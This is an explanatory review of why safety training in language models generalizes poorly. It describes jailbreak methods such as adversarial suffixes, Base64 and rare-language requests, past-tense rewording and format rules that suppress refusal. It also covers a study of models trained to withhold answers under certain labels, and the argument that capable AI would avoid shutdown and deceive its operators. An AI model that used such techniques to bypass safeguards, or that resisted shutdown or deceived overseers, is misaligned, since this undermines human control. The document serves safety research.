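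Safety data contains no requests with strings of nonsense attached, so a supporter of mismatched generalization could call these attacks a gap in coverage. But this stretches the idea of coverage a long way, because a developer could never list all such strings. The fragility account also fits the finding of Chang and colleagues that models with the same data but different pretraining runs fail on somewhat different jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues suggest instead that the suffix makes a compliant opening more likely, and that the model then keeps complying because its alignment is shallow. Success rates fall after deeper training, which partly supports their explanation, and the attacks that still succeed are the best evidence that fragility is a separate cause.

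In the detector results, the harm signal caught at least 91% of successful suffix attacks, so refusal seems more fragile than harm recognition. But those suffixes were designed to defeat refusal. Suffixes designed to hide the harm as well would be a harder test.

Fragility doesn't explain much about the jailbreaks that people find by hand. Translating a request or putting it inside a role play is a large change, and it often works on the first try. An explanation based on tiny, carefully optimized changes gives no particular reason to expect that.

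### Training that selects among existing behaviours

The explanations so far assume that safety training adds something to a model, even if not enough. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) consider a model that already contains several conditional policies, each of which acts one way in some contexts and another way elsewhere. Training may then change only which policy the model expresses.

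Suppose the model follows policy i with probability w_i, and that this policy earns an average reward r_i on the training tasks. The model's average reward is R = Σ w_i r_i. If each probability depends on an adjustable score, w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), then gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

ds_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R)

A policy gains probability when it earns more reward than the average. Over time, all the probability goes to the policies with the highest reward on the training tasks, regardless of how they behave elsewhere. If two policies earn the same reward in training, the one that was more probable at the start becomes more and more probable relative to the other.

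To demonstrate this, the team fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to mix two policies named Alice and Bob. Both policies covered the same multiple-choice science questions, labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and declined to answer under label B, and Bob did the reverse. The team then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, after which the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A, close to the original model's 65%, and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training only on label B had the opposite effect. Because the questions were the same under both labels, the model could still answer them but had learned to withhold its answers under the other label.

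In an experiment with 20 policies and six labels, reinforcement learning on three labels raised accuracy on those to about 60% and cut it to zero on the other three. In another version, the team labelled questions by year, and each policy answered questions up to a cut-off year and declined later ones. The team trained on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions. Each round fixed performance on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Regularly retraining such a model on recent tasks would not help it with the next year's tasks.

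The effect held in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two question sets replaced the artificial labels. It was less clear-cut when the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of a stated name. Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to make the set-up realistic in several ways at once, and they present their result as proof that such failures are possible, not as evidence that they are common.

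The study also didn't test harmful requests, and refusal was the failure in its experiments, not the goal. The mechanism could still apply to safety. If a model begins with some tendency to refuse harm in any form and a stronger tendency to refuse it only in ordinary English, safety training in English would reward both equally, and the narrower tendency would come to dominate. That would explain why refusal ends up narrow, but the study doesn't show that chatbots start with such a mixture.

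### Rivals and finer descriptions

An explanation rivals the two hypotheses only if it predicts something they don't, and shallow alignment mostly doesn't. Qi and colleagues attribute it to a kind of reply that the training data lacked, and they fixed most of the problem with 256 examples of that kind when they supplied the opening of the answer. This is a gap in the training data's coverage of replies, while mismatched generalization concerns gaps in its coverage of requests. Shallow alignment also adds a step to the competing objectives explanation, because a demand for a cheerful opening can defeat refusal only if refusal depends on how the reply begins.

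The harm and refusal signals are also compatible with both hypotheses. Requests in rare languages are a likely coverage gap, and many templates work by setting instructions against safety, yet in both cases the models often detected the harm and didn't refuse. The studies disagree about what happens inside a jailbroken model. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* used an artificial setting that also imitated competing objectives and adversarial attacks. Inputs that got past the safety training had activations close to those of safe inputs, and the researchers concluded that the model processes these inputs as if they were safe. Zhao and colleagues object to this kind of inference because activations at the end of the input may reflect the decision to answer, in which case jailbroken and harmless requests would look alike there because the model answers both. Their test with the reversed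 answers supports their explanation for suffixes and templates, but persuasion may actually change how the model interprets the request.

Su and colleagues' theory is close to the competing objectives explanation, since it attributes the failure of safety training to a penalty that works against the reward for safety. Its rival claim is that no achievable amount of safety data would be enough, but the evidence for that is weak as long as γ is unknown.

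The main explanations competing with mismatched generalization are fragility and conditional policies. If fragility is the cause, attacks should keep succeeding on kinds of input that the safety data already covers densely. If training selects among conditional policies, more safety training in English could weaken refusals elsewhere, whereas if the cause is only a coverage gap, those refusals should stay about the same or improve a little. A developer could test this by adding only English safety examples and measuring refusals of encoded requests at intervals.

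## Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

A jailbroken model loses its caution but keeps its knowledge and skill. People sometimes cite this as a small case of a broader thesis about AI, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Alignment here means that a system's goals match what people want from it, which covers far more than refusing harmful requests. According to the thesis, a sufficiently capable system's skills will carry over to situations it wasn't trained for, but the good behaviour it showed in training will not.

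### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects that some team will eventually build a system that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system would not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will fail at the same time.

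Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, as arithmetic underlies every fact about counting apples, so a system tends towards them from many starting points. He compares this to a well that draws in whatever comes near it. But the ability to think accurately and usefully doesn't determine a system's goals, and he sees no comparable well that draws those goals towards the ones its developers intended.

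Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, argues in a passage quoted in Byrnes (2025), *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, that "reality hits back" when a system has a wrong belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But a goal that fits every training case and departs from the intended one elsewhere causes no error in training, so nothing corrects it.

Soares adds that a system that seemed aligned can stop being aligned as it becomes more capable. A system can usually pursue its goal better if it stays switched on, so a trained habit of letting operators shut it down works against the goal. He expects the system to lose this habit as its reasoning improves.

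His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at spreading one's genes, and it left our ancestors with hunger and sexual desire, which served that end at the time. When humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

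Soares also describes in advance some evidence that would not reassure him. He imagines a company that trains its systems to pursue objectives described in English, let operators remove them from games, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy, but it has only seen its systems before the turn. Soares admits that his view is awkward to test, because most of the early evidence he expects is already available and sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems passing certain unspecified levels of ability without the turn.

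*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* restates the thesis in terms of how neural networks learn. Training favours simple solutions, which makes smart behaviour likely to carry over to new cases but does less for behaviour that fits human values. On this account, the main obstacle is not that a model misunderstands what its supervisors want.

### Judging outcomes and achieving them

Millidge (2024) argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training language models, that the reward model, which scores answers, usually generalizes better than the model that writes them. Millidge thinks this holds widely, because recognizing a good outcome is much easier than bringing it about.

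Reward models are often a small network, or even a single layer, attached to a large language model, and they work well although developers put little effort into them. In theory, too, checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. A judge who is unsure about an unfamiliar outcome can assume it is bad, but an agent that is unsure how to reach a goal still has to explore. Millidge also argues from everyday life that people seldom go wrong by mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. Much more often, they don't know what they want or can't get it. Small children know when they dislike something new long before they can do anything about it. A language model also absorbs human values during pretraining, because people write about them constantly.

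If this is right, values learned from familiar cases should extend to things that no system can do yet. Byrnes, summarizing this side, gives the example that he opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one.

Research on how models internally represent harm and refusal only partly supports Millidge. Aziz and colleagues found that in rare languages, models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones carried over further than their refusals did. But Soares worries about systems that judge well and act badly, and he already grants that models will learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer any other questions.

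Millidge concedes some of this. A reward model can have "adversarial modes", bad outcomes that it scores highly, and a more powerful model trained directly against it without restraint could find them. The KL penalty in InstructGPT was one such restraint. Millidge also says he does not fully understand how training instils values in a system that acts, and much of the dispute depends on that step.

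In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues against the analogy with evolution. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture passed on only one ten-thousandth of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope therefore attributes the human leap to learning that had previously been lost at death. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of tiny ones, so Pope sees no similar store of lost learning that an AI system could begin to use.

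He also denies that modern humans are an example of goals failing in a new situation. For that, a person would have to learn in the ancestral world and then move to the modern one. But everyone learns from birth in the world they live in, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs of one program on different data.

This removes a reason to believe the thesis but does not show that it is false. Pope also predicts that alignment techniques will mostly keep working after jumps in capability. He lists eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as better optimizers and ways to run large models on less memory. He expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance, and he urges researchers to measure the interference in randomly chosen pairs. He is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly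 refine their own training data, because the feedback could move them away from human values, but he still considers that risk manageable.

Pope's prediction is about whether a method still works on a new kind of model. A method can work on the new model and still leave new gaps. Safety training worked on plain requests for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but GPT-4's new ability to read Base64 opened a gap.

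### How much a system works on its own

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much a system does without supervision. He argues that scientific progress needs people to generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and accumulate them so that later work can build on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics.

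An AI system that did all of this by itself would keep changing its situation, since each discovery would give it new options and new ways of thinking. Its abilities would survive these changes because it could use experiments and logic to test ideas in any field, but it would have no similar test for whether an outcome is good. Pope expects AI systems to need new data from a field before they can get far in it, whereas Byrnes thinks good theories matter more, since they determine which data to collect and how to use it.

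Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. She corresponds to the programmers, and what a person learns in a lifetime corresponds to AI training. Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes as well as possible. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and an interest in novelty. She tests them in the Africa of the time, where they do well. When she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to change the appetites she gave them. Their drives are the same, but people have transformed their surroundings, and the drives now lead to behaviour Ev never expected.

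Byrnes leaves open whether Ev should be disappointed, since humans have not died out and might one day colonize the universe. He adds that she left them alone for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems much more closely. If people stay involved at every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, and the optimists' argument looks strong. But if the system works alone, its motives have to survive repeated changes in what it understands and can do.

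He leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build systems that work alone. In January 2025 he wrote that publicly available models did not combine the three abilities to any significant degree. That judgement is now nearly two years old, and the field moves fast. His version of the thesis applies to long, unsupervised work, whereas in a typical jailbreak a person sends a message and gets a reply.

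### From coverage gaps to goals

The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment can be about coverage, meaning that a model's refusals extend to fewer inputs than its abilities do. It can also be about goals, meaning that a capable system's goals fail to hold in new situations.

Jailbreaks support the coverage claim directly. GPT-4 could read Base64 but refused harmful requests in it less reliably than in plain English, and the models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests in rare languages than in common ones. Even here the failure was partial, since GPT-4 still refused most of the Base64 requests.

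Jailbreaks support the goal claim only if refusal expresses a goal, and it may not. Qi and colleagues showed that a model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. It could learn that without acquiring any aim of preventing harm, in which case no goal has failed. A defender of Soares can fairly reply that he predicted such shallow learning. So jailbreaks are evidence that good behaviour on training cases reveals little about what a system has learned, but not that a goal the system really had later failed.

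The argument also assumes that a jailbreak separates capabilities from alignment, but a jailbroken model is still doing what the user asks, which it learned to do largely in alignment training. Obedience generalized to encoded text much better than refusal did, although the instruction data probably contained little encoded text either. So the Base64 experiment compares two behaviours that developers deliberately trained, one of which generalized far. If trained dispositions could not generalize to new kinds of input, obedience should have failed on Base64 too.

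Wei and colleagues sent each request in many forms and checked whether any of them worked. A search like this finds the worst case, whereas the goal claim concerns what a system does by default. This difference shrinks when the system itself does the searching. An agent that compares thousands of plans and uses a learned sense of harm to reject the bad ones may settle on a harmful plan that it wrongly judges acceptable. It would then be exploiting a coverage gap in its own values, which is the danger Millidge describes in reward models. Coverage gaps therefore matter more to the goal claim as systems do more of their own planning.

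The two kinds of failure should also respond differently to correction. Zhou and colleagues nearly closed one coverage gap by retraining a model on 500 harmful requests, and in other cases a few examples can sometimes restore lost refusals. Soares expects a system past the turn to avoid shutdown, and to deceive its operators if that helps. Such a system would have reason to resist retraining, and there was no sign of resistance in the 500-example trial.

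Soares holds that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is, and he would presumably say the same of refusals that extended to every language and cipher. But if closing every gap in refusals would not lower someone's confidence in the goal claim, finding gaps should not raise it.

### Safe behaviour as a steeper function

Better evidence would come from systems that behave unsafely on new tasks when nobody is trying to trick them. Slutzky and colleagues study this in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, their paper on a drone and a customer-records agent. They argue that the safe way to do a task changes more sharply from one task to the next than the merely effective way does. If so, even a learner that has mastered safe behaviour on its training tasks will find it harder to work out a safe way to do a new task than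 an effective one.

They measure sharpness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's output can change with its input:

Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖ over all pairs of different inputs V₁ and V₂

The double bars measure size, so the ratio compares the distance between two outputs with the distance between the inputs that produced them. If a function has a constant of 2 and two tasks differ by 0.1, the right behaviours differ by at most 0.2, so the answer to one task is a good guide to the other. With a constant of 50, they can differ by as much as 5.

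The mathematics uses linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. A system's state changes at each step according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

Here x_t is a list of numbers that describes the state at time t, such as how far a machine is from its intended position. The action is u_t, and w_t is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The matrix A determines how the state would develop by itself, B determines the effect of actions, and D the effect of disturbances. At each step the agent receives the reward

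−xᵀQx − uᵀRu

which is highest when the state and the action are both near zero. The matrix R sets the cost of actions and stays fixed. Q determines which departures from zero matter most, and changing Q changes the task.

For each task, the best policy multiplies the state by a matrix K. The unsafe teacher treats disturbances as random, with an average of zero, and maximizes the average reward, which gives a matrix K_unsafe(Q). The safe teacher prepares for the worst disturbances of a limited total size, a requirement that engineers call H∞ robustness, and this gives K_safe(Q). Generalizing to a new task means working out the right K for a Q that was not in training. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

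Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

The bars around A, B and R⁻¹ now mean the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when the part of the state that persists longest is also the part that actions affect most strongly and with the least penalty.

In one set of simulations, ‖B‖ was 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1 and α was 0.9, so the theorem guarantees that the safe function is at least 0.243/‖A‖ times as steep as the unsafe one. When ‖A‖ is 0.05, and the state decays almost at once, this minimum is 4.9. When ‖A‖ is 0.35, it is 0.69, so the theorem does not settle which function is steeper. The proof also requires the matrices to share the same set of directions and the system to settle quickly by itself. In the simulations, the safe function was consistently steeper, even for random systems that broke these conditions.

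### A drone and a customer database

Slutzky and colleagues then trained students to copy a safe or an unsafe teacher and compared their errors on familiar and new tasks. In the first five rows of the table, the error is the average squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, relative to the size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. In the last two rows, it is the share of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

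| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic control | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Linear-quadratic control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Drone | Safe, avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | Safe, withstands gusts | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |

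The drone was a simulated quadcopter, and each task was to fly to a target. One safe teacher had learned to avoid 25 forbidden cubes placed at random. The other had learned to cope with gusts with a force of up to 20% of the drone's weight, which a second network chose to be as damaging as possible. Each student learned from 3,000 moments of flight towards 30 targets, and the researchers tested it on 10 others.

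On new targets, the error was about six times as large with the teacher that avoided cubes as with the unsafe teacher, and about eight times as large with the teacher that coped with gusts. The errors are still modest in absolute terms. An error of 144.69 means the student's actions typically differed from the teacher's by about 12% of their size, compared with 5% for the student of the unsafe teacher. Imitation error also doesn't measure how often a drone would have entered a forbidden cube.

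The other agent worked with customer relationship management software, in which companies keep records of clients and sales. It had 24 task templates for training and six for testing, such as creating an account with a given name and email address. The teacher was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The safe version received seven rules, such as to warn the user before saving personal data or before entering a clearly fake email address or a due date earlier than the start date. The student, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, saw only the teacher's actions, not the rules.

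On new templates, the error rose by 9.5 percentage points for the student with the safe teacher and by 1.2 points for the other. The test used only six new templates, though the researchers repeated the whole experiment with eight random seeds. Exact matching also marks a correct warning wrong if its wording differs slightly. Wording can't explain the whole gap, because the two students scored almost the same on familiar templates, but it might add to the gap when a warning concerns a kind of record the student has not seen.

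### From imitation to chatbots

Supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, one part of a chatbot's safety training, is imitation in the same sense. Like the customer-records student, the model may have to infer a policy from examples of compliance. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning do not work by imitation, and Slutzky and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only imitation.

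A chatbot also has to learn a different kind of function from the drone's. A safe route for the drone depends on where the target lies relative to 25 cubes, so a small change of target can require a large detour. But if a user translates a harmful request into Welsh, the right response is still a refusal, as covariate shift assumes. Because the correct response doesn't change, the steepness of the function can't explain why refusals fail in rare languages and ciphers. Steepness better explains failures at the border between harmful and harmless requests, where a few words about the user's purpose can reverse the right answer, as with the question about lethal doses.

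The safe and unsafe students in the study trained on the same tasks, so the safe student's worse results on new tasks can't come from narrower task coverage, the cause that mismatched generalization relies on. If safe behaviour is the steeper function, some of the gap would remain even if a developer's safety data were as broad as its other training data. However, the language-model student's pretraining had probably included much more about filling in forms than about these seven rules.

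None of these students had to keep a goal under pressure. A drone that strays into a forbidden cube on the way to a new target has copied its teacher badly, and it gains nothing by entering the cube. The experiments show that unsafe behaviour on new tasks can occur without an attacker. Supporting the goal claim would require finding a system that handles a new task competently, recognizes that its conduct breaks the rules it learned, and continues because the conduct serves some other end.

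## How to tell a coverage gap from a conflict of objectives

When a model answers some kind of harmful request, the remedy depends on the cause. A coverage gap calls for more varied safety data, while a conflict of objectives calls for training the model on which goal comes first. Developers can't tell which remedy will work from the size of the failure, but a few experiments on the same requests can help them choose.

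In a hypothetical case, a developer sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of four forms. Two of the forms include a strict rule about the reply's format that leaves little room for a refusal.

| Form of the request | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered properly |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 97 |
| English with the format rule | 8 | 96 |
| Welsh | 10 | 95 |
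| Welsh with the format rule | 46 | 94 |

The developer wants to know why the model answered 46 harmful requests in the last form.

### Ability in the unusual form

The harmless requests test whether the model can handle this form. It handled 94 of them, so confusion played little part in its refusals. If it had handled only 50, most of its refusals could have happened because it didn't understand the requests.

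This comparison is fair only if the harmless requests are about as difficult as the harmful ones. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammatical form and type of output.

The developer also has to separate replies that say the model can't help from replies that say it won't. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the action is harmful or forbidden, so a reply that only mentions a missing tool counts as a non-refusal, even though the model did nothing harmful. The paper notes that its refusal rates may depend on this definition, and that a model that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily willing to help. In the Welsh case, a reply such as "I don't speak Welsh well" belongs in its own category.

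### Harm recognition and compliance

Next, the developer asks the model, in a separate conversation, whether each of the 100 Welsh requests with the format rule is harmful. The table compares its answers with how it responded to the requests themselves.

| Model's verdict when asked | Answered the request | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 38 | 52 | 90 |
| Harmless | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

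The model called only five of the harmless requests harmful, so its judgments of harm are useful evidence. In 38 of the 46 failures, it could identify the harm but answered anyway. At most eight failures came from not recognizing the harm, and more Welsh examples of what counts as harmful might fix those.

If all 46 had fallen in the "harmless" row, the likely cause would be a gap in harm recognition or a disguise that worked. The 38 are harder to interpret because they could come from competing objectives or from a coverage gap that affects only refusal. The second is possible because models encode harm and refusal separately. Aziz and colleagues found such a pattern in rare languages, where no instruction competed with safety.

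In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) ran a similar comparison on five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios on each of seven topics, each in one version that asked the model to identify a harm and recommend protections and another that asked for help committing it. Two of the five models served as graders. Gemma 3 graded all the replies, including its own, and Llama 3.3 regraded a sample of 140. The table gives the share of requests for help that received substantive harmful guidance, and the share of the 100 model-scenario pairs per topic in which the model identified the harm well in one version but gave harmful guidance in the other.

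| Topic | Gave harmful guidance | Identified the harm, yet gave guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The models could explain what was wrong with a surveillance system and still design one. In a repeat with five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest average rates, at 16.4% and 9.4%. Bugaud reached these models through a coding product with its own filters, so the lower rates are for the models and the product's filters together.

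Bugaud lists thin safety data on some topics among five possible explanations for the pattern. He also notes that the topics with the lowest rates have dedicated criminal laws and the two with the highest don't. In some cases training may not have failed, because a developer could reasonably allow a model to help design a workplace monitoring system.

His test probably overstates recognition, because the prompt told the model there was a harm to identify, and a user asking for help gives no such hint. A neutral question that allows the answer "harmless" would be a stricter test. Researchers can also look for recognition in the harmful reply. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) labels harmful answers by whether they explicitly acknowledge the harm, but cautions that the label doesn't show whether the model recognized it internally. Reasoning models make the comparison easier, because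 some write about the harm before they answer.

### Taking out the competing instruction

Without the format rule, the model answers 10 of the Welsh requests instead of 46. If the number had stayed near 46, the rule would be irrelevant and a coverage gap would be the leading explanation.

The drop doesn't prove a conflict, though, because deleting the rule also makes the input more like the safety data, which probably contains few requests with format rules. The developer can separate the two effects by replacing the rule with an equally unusual one that doesn't discourage refusal, as Wei and colleagues did when they inverted their rules about wording. If the model answers 12 requests with the replacement, the content of the original rule accounts for 34 of the 46 answers and its strangeness for about two.

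This experiment detects only conflicts that the user added. Even the plainest harmful request asks for help, and training rewards the model for helping, so no version of the request is completely free of conflict.

### Adding a little safety data

A coverage gap should close when the developer adds examples from the uncovered region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) provide a clear example in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, although the models they tested are now old. They reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, trying 20 rewordings of each and counting a request as answered if any of them succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered none of the original requests and 74% of the reworded ones. Rewording the requests as questions about the future succeeded for 25%.

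They then fine-tuned the model on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed the refusals with different amounts of ordinary conversation. The last column covers 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the added data | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
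| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

At a 2% share, the rate at which the model answered harmful requests fell by 50 percentage points, while the rate at which it refused harmless ones rose by only three, as expected when training fills a coverage gap. From 5% upwards, almost no harmful answers were left to fix, and the extra weight on refusal mostly made the model refuse harmless requests. The test therefore has to measure both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused.

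Example refusals can teach a model how to resolve a conflict as well as fill a coverage gap, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the original failure was a coverage gap. In the Welsh case, the developer can test for each cause by training one copy of the model on refusals in Welsh without the format rule, and another on refusals in English with it. If only the first copy improves on Welsh requests with the format rule, the model lacked practice at refusing in Welsh. If only the second improves, it lacked practice at putting safety above format rules. If the first copy answers 14 of the 100 requests and the second answers 17, either kind of data repairs most of the failure, and the test doesn't show which cause is more likely.

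Safety training can sometimes fix a failure with data from outside the region where it occurred. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained on four languages and tested on ten, and safety also improved in low-resource languages (those with little text available) that were absent from the training. But *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, and that safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. So a coverage gap may remain if English data fails to fix a failure in Welsh, and even if it succeeds, there may have been a gap that was close enough to the English data for the training to carry over.

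### Changing the weights

The developer can also keep the data the same and change how much each goal counts in training, for example by tripling the weight of every safety example. This targets a conflict directly. In the numerical example based on InstructGPT, doubling the reward advantage of refusing raised the best refusal rate from 2.2% to 99.8%.

Raising the weight on safety training helps much less with a coverage gap than with a conflict of objectives, because a region without safety examples gets no direct safety training at any weight. The model's behavior there can change only if the higher weight makes refusals learned elsewhere generalize further. This does happen, and the usual sign is that the model becomes more cautious in general.

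Suppose tripling the weight cuts the 46 answers to 21, while proper answers to harmless requests in the same form fall from 94 to 81. The developer has reduced the failure partly by making the model refuse more requests of both kinds. If the harmless figure had stayed at 94, the case for a conflict would be much stronger, because the model would already have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones but given that distinction too little weight.

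Published experiments rarely isolate this change. The four mixtures that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used come close, since the same 394 refusals made up 2% to 30% of the data. But the amount of ordinary conversation also varied, and every mixture contained examples from the region where the model had failed.

### Failures with two causes

In the Welsh case, translating the requests into English while keeping the format rule cuts the answers from 46 to eight, which attributes 38 answers to the language. Dropping the rule while keeping the Welsh cuts them from 46 to 10, which attributes 36 to the rule. These add up to 74, but only 44 answers need explaining, since the model answers two requests even in English without the rule.

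The figures overlap because most of the failure occurs only when both causes are present. Welsh alone adds eight answers, and the rule alone adds six. One could split the 44 by averaging what each cause adds when it is introduced before the other and after it, which assigns 23 to Welsh and 21 to the rule. Game theorists divide the proceeds of a joint project this way. The shares always sum to the total, but the split is a convention, and removing either cause would still repair most of the failure.

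The size of the interaction between the two causes also depends on the scale used to measure it. On the percentage scale, adding their separate effects to the baseline predicts 16 answers, 30 fewer than the model gave. Statisticians often add effects on the log-odds scale instead, which means multiplying the odds of an answer. Plain Welsh multiplies those odds by about 5.4 and the rule by about 4.3. Together they predict 32 answers, 14 fewer than the model gave.

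Real failures can also have more than one cause. GPT-4 answered far more requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64 than the effect of each alone would suggest. Peláez-González and colleagues put attacks that use more than one weakness in a separate "mixed" class. Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of three role-play components and found that a component with a small effect on its own could become influential when combined with others.

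Different weaknesses may share a mechanism inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, derived a pattern of activations from one class of jailbreak and used it to make jailbreaks from very different classes less effective. If that holds generally, classifying attacks by the form of the input may separate ones that the model processes in much the same way.

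### Separating languages, models and requests

Each of the five experiments examines one failure. In the Stanford University study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) broke down a much larger set of results. They sent 315 requests in each of 10 languages to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly small and fast versions. They ran most models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected 10 replies to each request from each configuration. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million replies for safety.

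Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. An exam result depends on both the candidate's ability and the difficulty of the question, and the method estimates the two separately. Here the candidates are model configurations, the questions are harmful requests, and a right answer is a safe reply:

P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols have these meanings.

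- θ_j is the general robustness of configuration j.
- δ_jL is how much more or less robust that configuration is in language L than in English.
- β_i is how hard it is to reply safely to request i, estimated in English.
- γ_L is the extra difficulty that language L adds for every model and request.
- τ_iL is any further difficulty of request i in language L, once the other terms have done their work.
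- α_i is how sharply request i separates robust models from weak ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a configuration has average robustness (θ = 0.92), and a request has the average α of 2.72 and an invented β of −0.5. The formula gives a 98% chance of a safe reply in English. The chance is 91% in another language with the average δ of −0.26 and an invented γ of 0.3. It falls to 13% if the request also has a τ of 1.57, about the average size among the quarter of cases with the largest gaps. A gap specific to one request can therefore matter far more than the language as a whole.

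The data alone can't determine all of these numbers, because adding one to γ for Swahili and subtracting one from every Swahili τ would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a statistical method that keeps the other τ values near zero unless fitting the data requires otherwise.

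Some large τ values came from mistranslations rather than from the models. One request about starting a car without its key accounted for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Its Bengali translation asked how to warm up a car, so a model that gave instructions was answering a harmless question. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, but the researchers found six severe mistranslations among the extreme cases. Someone who looked only at attack success rates would have mistaken these errors for coverage gaps.

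The formula locates failures but only partly identifies their causes. A coverage gap in a language would produce a large γ or τ, or a clearly negative δ. But no term represents a competing instruction, so a request that sets helpfulness against safety in every language would get a high β.

### One dominant factor

Before fitting the formula, Zhang and colleagues used factor analysis to check whether one number per model was enough to describe its robustness. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that explain why results rise and fall together, and each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it accounts for. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, well above the ratio of 3 that they required. Configurations that handled one type of harm safely tended to handle the others safely too. On a second test set, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which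 they call borderline.

The inference that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism fits the work on refusal directions, but the factor analysis is weak evidence for it. A developer who invests heavily in safety training will probably improve refusals on every topic, and that would produce a dominant factor even if each topic had its own mechanism.

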